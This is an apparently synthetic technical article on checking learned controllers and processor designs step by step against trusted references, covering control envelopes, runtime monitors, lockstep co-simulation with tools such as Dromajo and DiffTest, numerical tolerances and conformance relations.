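# Checking Learned Controllers Step by Step Against a Trusted Reference Simulator or Specification

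## What is compared when a controller is checked against a reference

A controller is the part of a system that reads observations and chooses actions. Examples include a thermostat, a neural network that sets the speed of a self-driving car, and a language model that decides which software tool to call next. The last two are learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote down. This makes them hard to inspect in advance. One response is to check them while they run by comparing each step with a reference, which is a simulator, executable model or formal specification that people trust more than they trust the controller.

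Control engineers call whatever a controller acts on, including the surroundings, the plant. For a self-driving car, the plant is the vehicle, the road and the other traffic. A running system produces a trace, which is the recorded sequence of its observations, actions and states. A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and gives a verdict on whether the run satisfies a rule. The verdict can be yes or no, but Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, also allow "inconclusive", for a run that hasn't broken the rule so far but still might, and a probability between 0 and 1 that the run satisfies the rule.

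A mismatch is a step that the reference does not allow under the chosen comparison rule. Most of the difficulty in this kind of checking comes from that definition, because references differ in how much they specify, and the same step can be a mismatch under one rule but not under another.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) introduce their methods in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* with a car they call "cartoonishly simplified". The car is at position p on a straight line. Its controller picks a velocity v, which takes effect at once, and picks again at most T seconds later. The car must keep p above 0, as if a wall stood at 0. Suppose p is 2 m, T is 0.5 s, and a neural network picks v = −2.3 m/s, which sends the car towards the wall.

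### The action and the response

When a controller commands −2.3 m/s for a car 2 m from a wall, a checker can separately test whether that command was acceptable and whether the car then moved as the reference predicts. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), a method for deriving monitors from proved models, uses a different monitor for each test. The controller monitor checks whether the specification permits the chosen action in the current state. The model monitor checks whether the modelled plant could have moved from the first of two successive states to the second.

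The tests run at different times. A controller monitor runs after the controller chooses an action but before the system carries it out, so the system can still discard a bad action and use one from a simpler, trusted fallback controller. The plant's response can be observed only after it happens, and Mitsch and Platzer point out that a deviation may already have made the system unsafe by then.

Monitoring only the safety condition itself, p > 0, instead of running both tests would catch a violation too late to prevent it. If the network picks −5 m/s when the position is 2 m, the condition still holds at that moment, but half a second later the position is −0.5 m. Mitsch and Platzer make the same point with a water tank, where a monitor that waits for the level to pass the maximum reports the overflow only after it has happened.

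Comparing the action and the response separately also helps show what went wrong. Suppose the reference has its own controller, which outputs −2 m/s and brings the reference car to 1.00 m, while the sensors report the real car at 0.80 m. If the monitor instead feeds the network's actual command of −2.3 m/s into the reference, the predicted position is 2 − 0.5 × 2.3 = 0.85 m. So of the 0.20 m difference, 0.15 m comes from the network's faster approach and 0.05 m from the way the car moved.

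The two tests still depend on each other, because whether an action is acceptable depends on what the plant will do with it. A command of −3.9 m/s should leave the car 0.05 m short of the wall. If the car actually rolls at −4.1 m/s, it ends up 0.05 m past the wall, even though the controller monitor approved every command. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which tests each action against a plant that may differ from the model by a bounded amount. If the true velocity can differ from the commanded one by up to 0.3 m/s, only commands above −3.7 m/s are sure to keep the car off the wall, so the monitor rejects −3.9. The bound is an assumption that needs justification. They note that no safety guarantee is possible without a bound, since the real system might be arbitrarily far from the model.

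### One answer, a set of answers, or a distribution

The reference controller that picks −2 m/s gives exactly one answer in each state. If the comparison requires exact equality, the network's −2.3 m/s is a mismatch, even though the car comes to no harm. Exact equality suits references that fix everything of interest, as when two processors execute the same instruction and should end with the same register values. Even in hardware, it is often too strict. Chupilko and Kamkin (2013), in *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models*, run a hardware design and an executable model of it in parallel on the same inputs and match the outputs. The model is usually more abstract than the design, so a correct design may produce the same events in another order or leave some out. They therefore specify in advance how abstract the model is. The monitor uses this to expand the model's single run into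 a set of acceptable runs, and compares the design with that set.

Other references permit a range of actions from the start. One example is a control envelope, the set of actions that a specification permits in a given state. For the car, the envelope contains every velocity v with p + Tv > 0. This condition is enough because at constant velocity the position after t seconds is p + tv, which for a negative v is lowest at the end of the interval, when t = T. With the numbers above, 2 + 0.5v > 0 allows any v above −4 m/s, so the network's −2.3 and the reference controller's −2 are both inside the envelope. Prebet and colleagues use a theorem prover to show that every controller that stays within this envelope keeps p above 0 for as long as it runs.

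A reference is underspecified if it permits several behaviours or omits some situations. This is useful here because a single proof applies to every controller that obeys the inequality, however it works internally. But satisfying the envelope doesn't show that a controller drives well, since a car that never moves also satisfies it.

Predictions about the plant can also allow a range of values. Under exact equality, the observed 0.80 m does not match the predicted 0.85 m, but hardly any physical measurement would match exactly. If the specification guarantees only that the true velocity is within 0.2 m/s of the commanded velocity, the next position can be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95 m, so 0.80 m is consistent with the specification.

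Imprecise sensors widen the set further. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, consider readings that may be wrong by up to a known amount Δ. Their monitor accepts a pair of readings if, under the model, some true value within Δ of the earlier reading could have led to some true value within Δ of the later one. Suppose that Δ is 3 cm and the car holds its commanded speed exactly. Its true starting position was between 1.97 and 2.03 m, so it should have ended between 0.82 and 0.88 m. The reading of 0.80 m means its true final position was between 0.77 and 0.83 m. These ranges overlap, so there is no mismatch. If the sensor were accurate to 2 cm, the ranges would not overlap, and the same reading would be a mismatch.

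A reference may also give a distribution. Suppose a simulator includes random wheel slip and predicts the next position as a bell curve centred on 0.85 m with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The observed 0.80 m is then one standard deviation off, and a car that matches the simulator perfectly will miss by at least that much in about one step out of three. If the standard deviation were 0.01 m, such a car would miss by that much in fewer than one step in a million. A bell curve gives every position some probability density, so 0.80 m is possible under either curve, and someone has to choose a cut-off before it can count as a mismatch.

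The same holds for actions. If a reference driver picks −2.3 m/s one time in twenty, a single −2.3 from the network does not contradict the reference, but a long run of them in the same situation would. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that specifications for learned components will often need to be set-valued or probabilistic, because the components are stochastic and true-or-false properties fit them badly.

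### Live checks, proofs and recorded runs

The inequality p + Tv > 0 can be checked at run time or before deployment. At run time, the monitor inserts the current position and chosen velocity at every step and evaluates one line of arithmetic. Before deployment, engineers can try to prove that the network's output satisfies the inequality for every p above 0. Prebet and colleagues describe such proofs as a compute-intensive numerical analysis of the network. If a proof succeeds, the operator can run the network without a monitor, which matters where no sensible fallback exists. As Leucker and Schallhart explain, verification in advance has to cover all executions of a system, whereas a monitor deals only with the current one. Monitoring is therefore much easier and works on a black box, but its result covers only the steps it has checked.

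A proof applies only to a model, and the live check of the plant is meant to fill that gap. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, remarks that renaming a verified bouncing-ball model's file to "car" and proving it again makes no actual car any safer. Better models help, but only measurements on the road can show whether the road today behaves like the modelled road.

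Engineers can also run the comparison on stored traces. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) uses the usual terms, online monitoring for checks made in real time and offline monitoring for checks made afterward. Offline checks have time to be thorough, but they cannot intervene in the run. They are also a good way to test the monitor itself. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) describes how developers mark the points in recorded or simulated runs where they expect an alarm, run the monitor over the data and investigate every difference.

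Recorded runs are less useful for judging a new controller, because a log made with one network shows only how the plant responded to that network. Engineers can give a newer network the recorded position of 2 m and check its chosen velocity against the envelope. But if that velocity differs from the recorded one, the rest of the log doesn't show what would have happened with the newer network.

### Missed violations and false alarms

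A monitor can miss a violation, reporting no mismatch when the system misbehaved, or raise a false alarm, reporting a mismatch when the system behaved acceptably. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of ways to judge test results, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the same two errors against a "ground truth", an imaginary judge who is always right. They call a checker sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A missed violation therefore breaks soundness, and a false alarm breaks completeness. They add that a checker cannot in general be both sound and complete.

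If all that matters is avoiding the wall, requiring an exact match with the reference controller's −2 m/s would raise a false alarm at the harmless −2.3 m/s, and at almost every other step of the drive. Statistical cut-offs produce false alarms at a predictable rate. For example, a rule that flags the least likely 1% of positions, applied twice a second, will raise about 72 false alarms an hour even if the car is modelled perfectly.

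Missed violations tend to come from quantities that nobody thought to compare. Suppose the network picks −3.6 m/s, which the envelope allows with 0.2 m to spare, but the computer stalls and the next decision comes after 0.6 s instead of 0.5 s. The car is then 0.16 m beyond the wall, even though every command was within the rules. For this reason, the water-tank monitor of Mitsch and Platzer also checks the time elapsed between decisions. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives a similar example from ordinary software, in which a program that returns 4 for 2 + 2 passes the obvious test but is still broken if it takes ten hours.

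The reference can also be wrong. Platzer's model of a bouncing ball assumes, for convenience, that the ball leaves the ground as fast as it hit it. Real balls lose speed when they bounce, so they violate both the controller monitor and the model monitor derived from this model. But Platzer set out to prove only that the ball stays between the ground and its starting height, which is still true of a ball that loses speed. A mismatch shows that the system and the reference disagree, but finding out which is wrong takes further work.

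### Earlier forms of the idea

Software testers have long used the word oracle for a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. Barr and colleagues trace the term to William Howden in 1978. In 1980, Elaine Weyuker argued that a complete oracle seldom exists and that testers rely on partial ones. Runtime verification grew out of model checking, the exhaustive search of a system's possible executions, and replaced the hand-written oracle with monitors that a program generates from a formal specification. Spaceflight contributed the practice of comparing redundant machines. According to NASA's *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, the designers of the Space Shuttle distrusted built-in test circuits because failures in such circuits had led to false conclusions on earlier programmes. They preferred to compare a device's data with similar data from other devices. This method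 has no trusted reference, and it fails when all the devices share a fault. Four Shuttle computers ran the same flight software, and NASA loaded a fifth with independently written code because one error could strike all four. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes two essentially independent software systems on board.

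## Running a system and its reference in lockstep

Unlike the Shuttle's designers, who compared similar devices with one another, processor designers have a reference they trust. Before a new chip goes to the factory, they simulate its detailed circuit design and run a program on the simulated chip. They run the same program on an instruction-set simulator, which is much simpler and reproduces only what each instruction should do. Whenever the simulated chip completes an instruction, the instruction-set simulator completes one too, and a monitor compares the results. Lockstep means advancing a system and its reference together and comparing them at every step. Software testers use almost the same procedure on databases and file systems.

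### The basic loop

*Effective Processor Verification with Logic Fuzzer Enhanced Co-simulation* (Kabylkas, Thorn and colleagues, 2021) presented Dromajo, a reference simulator for processors that use RISC-V, an open standard for what a processor's instructions do. Engineers load the same snapshot of memory and registers into Dromajo and the processor design being tested. Each time the design completes an instruction, the test set-up passes Dromajo the instruction, its address and any data it stored. Dromajo then executes one instruction of its own and compares the results. The simulation halts if anything differs.

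For the software version, Well-Typed (2022), a programming consultancy, uses a file system as its example. The test generates a random sequence of calls, such as creating a directory or writing to a file, and sends each call to both the real file system and a small model of one. The test compares only the responses, because the real file system is a black box. The model still has to track the contents, because nobody can judge the result of a read without knowing what was in the file (Well-Typed, 2019).

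Some of the system's responses can never be identical to the model's. For example, opening a file returns a handle, a token the program later uses to refer to that file, and the model cannot reproduce the operating system's token. The responses therefore have to agree only "up to some notion of observability", as de Vries (2026) writes in the description of *quickcheck-lockstep*, a library for this kind of testing. The tester writes a projection, a function that keeps the comparable parts of a response and blanks out the rest. Here it keeps text and error messages and blanks out handles. If the file system returns the wrong handle, the monitor detects the error only when a later call uses the handle and gets the wrong result.

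In both fields the loop looks like this:

```
put the system and the reference in the same start state
for each step k:
    input = next instruction or call
    a = system.step(input)
    b = reference.step(input)
    if project(a) != project(b):
        report k, input, a and b
        stop
```

Each step in a lockstep comparison takes more work than it appears to, including starting both systems in the same state. *Randomized Testing of RISC-V CPUs using Direct Instruction Injection* (Joannou, Rugg and colleagues, 2023) describes TestRIG, a framework that runs random instructions on a RISC-V design and on a formal model of the instruction set. TestRIG requires both to reset to zeroed registers and zeroed memory. One implementation did not initialise its floating-point registers, and the tests kept producing trivial mismatches until the team put a fixed initialisation sequence at the start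 of each test.

Giving both sides the same input is difficult because a processor normally fetches its next instruction from an address that depends on earlier results, so after one wrong jump the two machines are running different code. TestRIG avoids this by sending both machines the next instruction directly, whatever address they have reached. Processors also start some instructions and then cancel them, so the most mature version of TestRIG numbers the injected instructions to keep the two sequences aligned.

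The system and its reference must also use the same definition of a step. *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification* (Moussa, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies lockstep to Vortex, an open-source graphics processor that executes each instruction on several lanes of data at once. Vortex can finish a later instruction before an earlier one, while its reference finishes instructions in program order. A single load from memory may also appear in Vortex's output as several partial records, as data arrive for different lanes. Comparing the two sets of records by position would therefore produce mismatches even in a correct run. Before comparing them, the monitor sorts Vortex's records in the order the instructions were issued, then merges the records that belong to the same instruction.

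Stopping at the first mismatch leaves the engineer with few possible causes to check, and many tools narrow them further by shortening the failing input. They delete part of the input, run the loop again and keep the shorter version if it still fails. A reference makes this easy because it supplies the expected result for whatever input remains. Joannou and colleagues collected 3,509 shortened failures while developing a security extension for RISC-V. Their median length was 3 instructions, compared with 561 for tests in a standard hand-written suite and 15,339 for tests from a widely used random generator.

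### Four ways to compare a processor with its reference

Taylor, in *RISC-V Testing*, distinguishes four checking styles. In signature checking, the test program fills a region of memory, called the signature, with results for comparison at the end. Trace comparison compares the two recorded logs after the run. Synchronous lockstep is the loop described above. Asynchronous continuous comparison adds a way to resynchronize the two sides after an outside event such as an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor suspend its program and run other code.

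| Style | When a fault shows | What it points to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final signature | After the test | A wrong value in the signature | Many faults never reach the signature |
| Recorded trace | After the test | The first logged instruction that differs | An interrupt puts the logs out of line |
| Synchronous lockstep | When the instruction completes | The instruction, with the state of both sides | Cannot follow interrupts |
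| Asynchronous continuous comparison | When the instruction completes | The same, including around interrupts | Needs extra machinery to resynchronise |

Kabylkas and colleagues describe two more problems with checking only the final state. A later, correct result can overwrite a wrong value before the check, and if the wrong value survives, the instruction that caused it may have run much earlier. Comparing the entire trace solves both problems. However, Taylor reports that a popular trace-comparison tool skips some instructions without warning. In one of its test runs it compared fewer than half, so a "pass" there means much less than it seems to.

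Lockstep also avoids the need to finish a failed run, and it can compare every register after every instruction, including registers that the instruction should not change. Taylor shows a short asynchronous run with 114,943 completed instructions, 214 interrupt events and 515,784 separate comparisons. Taylor works for Synopsys, which sells the tool used in that run, and knows of no other tool that does this. But Dromajo also makes its simulator take an interrupt when the design does, so the basic technique is not unique to one vendor.

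### What breaks the loop

The loop assumes that the same start state and inputs lead to the same result. Interrupts are the standard counterexample. *Functional Verification for Agile Processor Development* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares three correct responses to the same interrupt. A simple five-stage processor typically takes it at the instruction it is decoding. XiangShan, a high-performance open-source processor, takes it at the oldest instruction that it can safely interrupt. An instruction-set simulator has no pipeline and takes it at the next unfinished instruction. The RISC-V standard allows all three, but the basic loop raises a false alarm whenever the simulator and the design take the interrupt at different instructions.

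Timing causes similar problems even without an interrupt. Processors have a register that counts clock cycles, but a simulator that executes one instruction at a time has no clock cycles to count. If a program branches on the counter's value, the processor and the simulator can take different branches. On a chip with several cores, the result of a load may also depend on which core reached the memory first.

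Contact with the world outside the simulation can also cause false mismatches. Kabylkas and colleagues found them when they loaded test programs through a device interface to the host computer, a common method that made their simulations depend on how busy that computer was. They removed the problem by filling the memory before the simulation started.

Random choices can also make a real failure impossible to repeat. Taylor criticises one test generator for using random solvers without a seed, the number from which a random generator starts. Without a seed, nobody can regenerate the test that exposed a bug.

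In all these cases the standard permits several behaviours, and the simulator implements only one of them. A reference could track every permitted state at once, as a later section discusses. For processors, it usually takes less work to find out which behaviour the design implements, check that the standard permits it, and make the reference match.

### Recording the unpredictable part as an input

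DiffTest, the lockstep framework that Xu and colleagues describe, works this way. Its "diff-rules" state where a correct design may differ from the reference. Some differences are fixed features of a design, such as how many bits of a register it implements. Engineers can set these in the reference before the run, and Xu and colleagues count at least 120 such rules for one group of control registers. The other rules need information from the run itself. For these, the middle of the loop changes:

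```
    a, event = system.step(input)
    if event is not legal at this point:
        report a mismatch and stop
    b = reference.step(input, event)
```

The event is whatever the reference could not have predicted, such as which interrupt the design took and at which instruction. The reference then takes the same interrupt at the same instruction, both sides run the same interrupt-handling code, and the monitor keeps comparing every instruction.

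Page faults need a more careful rule. A processor translates the addresses in a program using a table in memory, and it raises a page fault if it finds no valid entry. Suppose a program has just added an entry, but the entry is still in a buffer on its way to memory. The design may read the old table and raise a fault, while the simple reference uses the new entry at once and continues. The standard permits the design's behaviour, so DiffTest lets the design raise a page fault where the reference would not, and makes the reference raise one too. Their registers must then match again.

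The rule for loads has the clearest legality check. For example, the reference's memory might hold a 5 at an address where the design loads a 7. DiffTest keeps a separate record, the Global Memory, of the values the design's cores have sent to their shared caches. If that record shows that another core could have written the 7, DiffTest copies it into the reference's memory and register, and the run continues. Otherwise, the monitor reports a mismatch.

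This check caught a bug that few tests would have reached. XiangShan had been running a database benchmark on two cores for over 168 hours, about three billion simulated cycles, when a loaded value did not match the Global Memory. The second-level cache had mishandled two overlapping requests for the same block of data. DiffTest takes regular snapshots of the simulation, so the engineers could replay the last 30,800 cycles in detail in three minutes instead of repeating the week-long run.

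Moussa and colleagues apply the same idea in two passes to programs in which cores race for the same memory. The first pass records what the design loaded at each racing instruction, and the second reruns the reference with those values as inputs. In their main example, 20 such loads had led to 138 differing results, and after the second pass none of the 5,432 completed instructions differed. In a test with interrupts, the number of mismatches fell from 116 to 7 and stayed at 7. The method identifies a load by its instruction and by how many times the program has reached that instruction. The design and the reference took the interrupt at different points, so their counts no longer agreed. The team left these seven mismatches unresolved, although the final memory contents matched.

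### What the recording hides

If the reference takes a value from the system, the monitor can no longer check whether that value was right, but it can still check whatever the system computes from it. Taylor gives the cycle counter as an example. The reference copies the design's count, which lets the monitor check the rest of the program, but engineers then have to verify the counter in some other way.

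*VSpector* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026) found a real bug that this blind spot had hidden. Processors count events such as cache misses, and when one of these counters overflows, XiangShan should set a bit that requests an interrupt, but it raised the request for only one clock cycle. If software wrote to the same register in that cycle, even to change a different bit, the write overrode the request. The counter's overflow flag stayed set, which blocked any further request, so the interrupt never came.

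DiffTest could not detect this. Its reference holds the event counters at zero, as the standard permits, and so never produces an overflow. Comparing the request bit directly would have raised a false alarm at every correct overflow, so DiffTest copies the bit from the design into the reference. When the design lost the request, DiffTest copied a zero into the reference, and the two matched.

A better legality check would help, but it is hard to write one that works on a single step. The standard requires the bit to be set "eventually, but not necessarily immediately", so a zero is legal at any given moment. Only a rule that spans several steps could catch the missing interrupt.

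How much a recording hides therefore depends on the legality check. DiffTest accepts a surprising load only if another core could have written the value. The two-pass method for Vortex treats a differing load as the outcome of a race, although it could also be a fault in the load itself. Moussa and colleagues state this assumption and confirmed it for their main example by tracing the first differing load to a word that no core had yet overwritten, but they do not claim to have shown it in general.

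### What lockstep has found

Kabylkas and colleagues tested three open-source RISC-V processors, CVA6, BlackParrot and BOOM, all of which could reportedly boot Linux. Dromajo alone found nine bugs, including one that made CVA6 compute −1 divided by 1 as 0. The team then added a "logic fuzzer", which randomly disturbs parts of the design that should affect only its speed, for instance by signalling that a queue is full when it still has room. With the same test programs, the total rose to thirteen bugs, all confirmed by the designers. The fuzzer also raised two false alarms. Two of the four additional bugs froze the design. A lockstep set-up therefore also needs a time limit, because a frozen processor completes no more instructions to compare.

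Within ten seconds, TestRIG found a cache bug in the Flute processor that the standard unit tests had missed. The designers had specified a cache that could hold a block of data in either of two places, but that version could not boot an operating system, and Flute had ended up with a simpler cache of half the size. The failing test, once shortened, had only three memory operations: a load, a store and another load. The cause was one missing line of code, and the team fixed it within the hour.

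Lockstep testing finds bugs that other tests miss, but it may still miss some. RISC-V International's *TestRIG* (2025) explains that random tests cannot cover every possible sequence of instructions.

Jia and colleagues give some idea of how many bugs lockstep checking can miss. Their tool, VSpector, uses a language model to compare a processor's source code with the written RISC-V standard, rule by rule, without running anything. It found 73 bugs in the processors CVA6 and XiangShan, 42 of them previously unknown. They also ran DiveFuzz, a recent tool that generates random programs for lockstep checking, for 24 hours on each processor. It ran 362,368 programs and found two of the 73 bugs, neither of them new. It missed some, like the lost interrupt, because the reference lacked the relevant behaviour, and others because no program produced the rare sequence of events that exposes the bug.

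The comparison is a little unfair to lockstep, since a day is short compared with the week XiangShan's cache bug took to appear. DiveFuzz also found four bugs that VSpector didn't report. VSpector makes more work for its users, because nearly a third of its final reports were false alarms. The two methods look complementary.

Speed matters because lockstep comparison covers only what runs. In tests by Xu and colleagues, software simulated XiangShan at about 3,300 clock cycles per second. *FERIVer* (2025) uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, to speed up the comparison for RISC-V processors.

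Lockstep comparison can also help build a system. In *Toward Automated Virtual Electronic Control Unit (ECU) Twins* (2026), an AI coding agent writes a software model of a processor for testing car electronics. A test harness runs each instruction on both the new model and a trusted simulator, then compares registers, flags and memory effects. The mismatches guide repairs to the model.

Some of the bugs found by running in lockstep are in the reference. A campaign with DiffTest on a small processor, NutShell, found 33 bugs in the design that an existing fuzzing method had missed, and 18 in the reference model. On Vortex, lockstep runs exposed a fault in how the reference fetched instructions. A later section covers how to build a trustworthy reference.

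The monitor can also fail, since one that compares nothing never reports a mismatch. Moussa and colleagues check for this by flipping one bit in one of the design's results and requiring the monitor to identify the exact instruction and lane. They once nearly accepted a "pass" from such a test in which nobody had switched on the fault, and now check for the message confirming the injection before trusting the outcome.

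### Logging a learned controller's inputs

A learned controller has the same kinds of unpredictable input as a processor. It reads sensors, may choose actions at random, and may carry memory from one step to the next. A lockstep comparison has to record all of these as inputs and check the legality of each separately.

The log should contain each observation exactly as the network received it, after any cropping or rounding, along with its arrival time. If the reference reads its own simulated sensor, the network and the reference will receive slightly different positions and may output different actions for that reason alone.

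But sharing the observation creates the same blind spot as copying the interrupt bit. Suppose the car from the previous section is 2 m from the wall when its position sensor freezes. The network outputs −2.3 m/s, which the control envelope permits at 2 m. Half a second later the car is at 0.85 m, but the sensor still reads 2 m, so the network outputs −2.3 m/s again and the envelope permits it again. The car ends up 0.30 m beyond the wall with no mismatch reported. The missing legality check is the model monitor, which would have detected after the first command that the reading had not dropped by the expected 1.15 m.

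This comparison is resynchronised because the reference restarts from the observed position at every step. In a free-running comparison, the reference continues from its own previous state, so small differences can build up, as the next section explains. Processor lockstep is mostly free-running, since the reference keeps its own registers and copies from the processor only the few values it cannot predict.

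When a reference chooses actions at random, recording its random draws can let a checker compare each action with a single correct answer instead of a distribution. Suppose that the reference driver draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks −2.3 m/s if the number is below 0.05, and −2 m/s otherwise. Without the draw, neither action contradicts the reference. If the recorded draw is 0.03, only −2.3 m/s is correct. This works only if the controller turns random numbers into actions in the same way as the reference, as a faster version of the same network might. Recording the seed is enough if the controller and the reference also use their random numbers in the same order; otherwise the log must include the draws themselves. The draws need a separate test, because a broken generator that always returned 0.03 would make the car pick −2.3 m/s every time and still match the reference at every step.

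Finally, the log must include the controller's internal state and the version of its weights. A network with memory may respond differently to the same 2 m reading depending on what came before, and a language model's next tool call depends on the conversation so far. If engineers replay step 500 with an empty memory, they may get a different action from the logged one and mistake this for a fault, or fail to reproduce a real one. Dromajo's snapshots have a similar limitation. They restore the registers and main memory but leave the caches in their reset state, along with the branch predictors, which guess where a program will jump next. Kabylkas and colleagues warn that a bug that depends on the lost state may not appear.

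## How much numerical disagreement to allow

A monitor can require a processor's registers to match the reference exactly, but it needs a tolerance when comparing a car's measured position. The size of that tolerance should depend mainly on how long the reference simulator has run without correction.

### Drift

Suppose that a reference started from the car's exact state is wrong by at most d after one step, and that a step multiplies any difference already present by at most L. In a free-running comparison, each step stretches the old error and adds a new one:

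```
error after 1 step:    at most d
error after 2 steps:   at most Ld + d
error after 3 steps:   at most L²d + Ld + d
error after n steps:   at most d(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)
```

The last line is the sum of a geometric series. It holds for any L except 1, where the sum is simply nd.

For d = 0.001 m and 50 steps, the bound is 5 mm if L is 0.8, 5 cm if L is 1, and about 45 m if L is 1.2. A car that follows a fixed list of velocity commands has L = 1, because two cars that start 1 cm apart and receive the same commands stay 1 cm apart. A controller that keeps steering towards a target can bring L below 1. A pole balanced on its end has L above 1, because it falls faster the further it leans. The bound is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel, but a tolerance of 45 m would hide almost any fault. Processor lockstep can run for billions of cycles without resynchronization because its d is 0, so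 the bound is 0 for any L.

In a resynchronised comparison, which restarts from the observed state, the error stays at d = 0.001 m whatever L is, provided the observations are perfect. If the sensor can be wrong by up to m, the reference can start that far from the true state, one step can increase this error to Lm, and the final reading can add another m. The tolerance therefore has to be d + (L + 1)m. For a sensor accurate to 2 cm and an L of 1.2, that comes to 4.5 cm, nearly all of it due to the sensor.

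Restarting also hides small errors that always point the same way. Suppose the sensor is perfect, the tolerance is 2 mm, and the car rolls 1 mm further in each step than the simulator predicts. Every step passes, but at two steps a second the errors add up to 7.2 m in an hour. This doesn't harm a controller that reads its true position at each step, but a route planned an hour ahead with the same simulator would end 7.2 m from where the car does.

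A running total of the signed differences would expose the bias. Over the hour, 1 mm errors that were equally likely to go either way would typically add up to about 8 cm, not 7.2 m. (A later section covers statistical tests of such noise.) Engineers can also restart the reference every ten steps instead of every step, which gives errors some time to build up. With an L of 1.2, the drift bound after ten steps is still only 2.6 cm.

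### Correct programs that part at a threshold

The drift bound needs a finite L, but ordinary software often has no useful one. Suppose a car should brake once it has rolled more than 0.6 m, and it has rolled 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m in three steps. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A car whose program adds from the left therefore brakes, while one whose program adds from the right keeps rolling at 2 m/s. Half a second later, the two cars are 1 m apart. Neither program has a bug, but a difference in the sixteenth decimal place has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁶ in this one step.

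*The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) identified a difficulty in systems that run several independently written versions of a program and look for a consensus among their outputs. It shows that when versions make decisions by comparing finite-precision results, nobody can guarantee that the decisions will agree. Correct versions may then produce completely different outputs, and the system may find no consensus even though no version has failed.

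Adding a tolerance inside the programs doesn't help, because it only moves the threshold. If both brake only above 0.601 m, some other set of readings will fall on either side of that value. It is better to put the tolerance in the monitor, which can check the number that decided the branch. If that number was within rounding error of the threshold, the monitor can accept either decision and continue the reference on the branch that the car took. This is the same technique as passing a recorded interrupt to a processor's reference. The log must contain the deciding number, because the outputs show only that one car braked and the other didn't.

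### Errors in time as well as value

Physical systems seldom make sudden changes at exactly the predicted moment. Suppose a simulator predicts that a car will change gear at 10.0 s, dropping the engine speed from 4,000 to 2,800 revolutions per minute (rpm), but the real car changes gear at 10.1 s. For a tenth of a second, the two engine speeds differ by 1,200 rpm. An rpm tolerance wide enough to accept this would also accept a gearbox that never changed gear. Similarly, if a bouncing ball hits the ground at 5 m/s but 10 ms late, its velocity is briefly wrong by 10 m/s, while its position is wrong by only 5 cm.

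Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore use a conformance relation with two tolerances, τ for time and ε for value. Two traces y and y′ are (τ, ε)-close if

- for every point of y, at time t and after j jumps, there is a point of y′ at some time s, also after j jumps, with |t − s| < τ and ‖y(t, j) − y′(s, j)‖ < ε, and
- the same holds with y and y′ exchanged.

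A jump is a sudden change, such as a gear change. If the monitor can't observe jumps, the definition omits the jump count. With τ = 0.15 s and ε = 50 rpm, the late gear change passes and a missing one fails. The condition must also hold with y and y′ exchanged. Otherwise, a car could skip a brief action in the reference, such as a tap on the brakes, and every point in the car's trace would still have a matching point in the reference trace.

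A live monitor has to wait τ before it can report a mismatch, because the reading that matches the present one may come up to τ later. Clock drift also uses up the tolerance. If the simulator's clock runs 0.1% fast and the clocks are never resynchronized, drift alone reaches a τ of 0.15 s in two and a half minutes.

Two traces that are close under one pair of tolerances are also close under any larger pair. Abbas and colleagues use this to find the smallest workable tolerances by binary search, but a smaller time tolerance τ may require a larger value tolerance ε, so the result is a set of trade-offs rather than a single best pair. Their main example is a fuel controller that uses look-up tables where its model uses polynomials. The designer expects some error in value, and some delay because reading a table is usually faster than computing a polynomial. The method searches for an input that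 makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerances allow. If it finds none, that is evidence of conformance but not proof.

Mohaqeqi and Mousavi (2016) point out in *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata* that tolerances add up along a chain of models. If a simple model is within 0.1 s and 50 rpm of a detailed simulator, and the simulator is within 0.05 s and 30 rpm of the car, then the simple model is only guaranteed to be within 0.15 s and 80 rpm of the car. They also note that the definition of closeness ignores discrete actions, so a thermostat that sends an "off" command and one that sends nothing can count as close if the temperatures match. They propose treating each action as a signal that takes only the values 0 and infinity, so that a missing action produces a difference larger than any finite ε.

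### What a model's good behaviour implies about the system

(τ, ε)-closeness also allows events within the time tolerance to occur in a different order. A relation named after Anatoliy Skorokhod preserves their order. It requires a single retiming, which is a continuous, strictly increasing function r that matches each time t in one trace with a time r(t) in the other. For every t, r(t) must be within τ of t, and the matched values must be within ε of each other. Because r is increasing, it can stretch or squeeze time but not reorder it.

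Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues (2020) compare these relations in *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space*. Traces that agree within ε at every moment are also Skorokhod-close, and Skorokhod-close traces are also (τ, ε)-close, but neither implication holds in reverse. They needed time tolerance to find diesel cars whose emission controls work properly only in the official test. One way to find such a car is to drive a slight variation of the test and see whether emissions rise out of proportion. But if a human driver follows the variation a moment late, the speed trace looks very different when compared point by point. Under the older definition, which compares only values, the test is then inconclusive however high the emissions are. With time tolerance, the check flagged a case that the older definition missed.

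The choice of relation decides which properties of a model carry over to the system. The following consequences come straight from the definitions, for τ = 0.1 s and ε = 0.05 in the units of the signal, without jump counts:

| True of the model | If the system is (τ, ε)-close | If the system is Skorokhod-close |
|---|---|---|
| Position stays above 0.30 m | Stays above 0.25 m | Stays above 0.25 m |
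| Speed falls below 1 m/s within 5 s | Below 1.05 m/s within 5.1 s | Below 1.05 m/s within 5.1 s |
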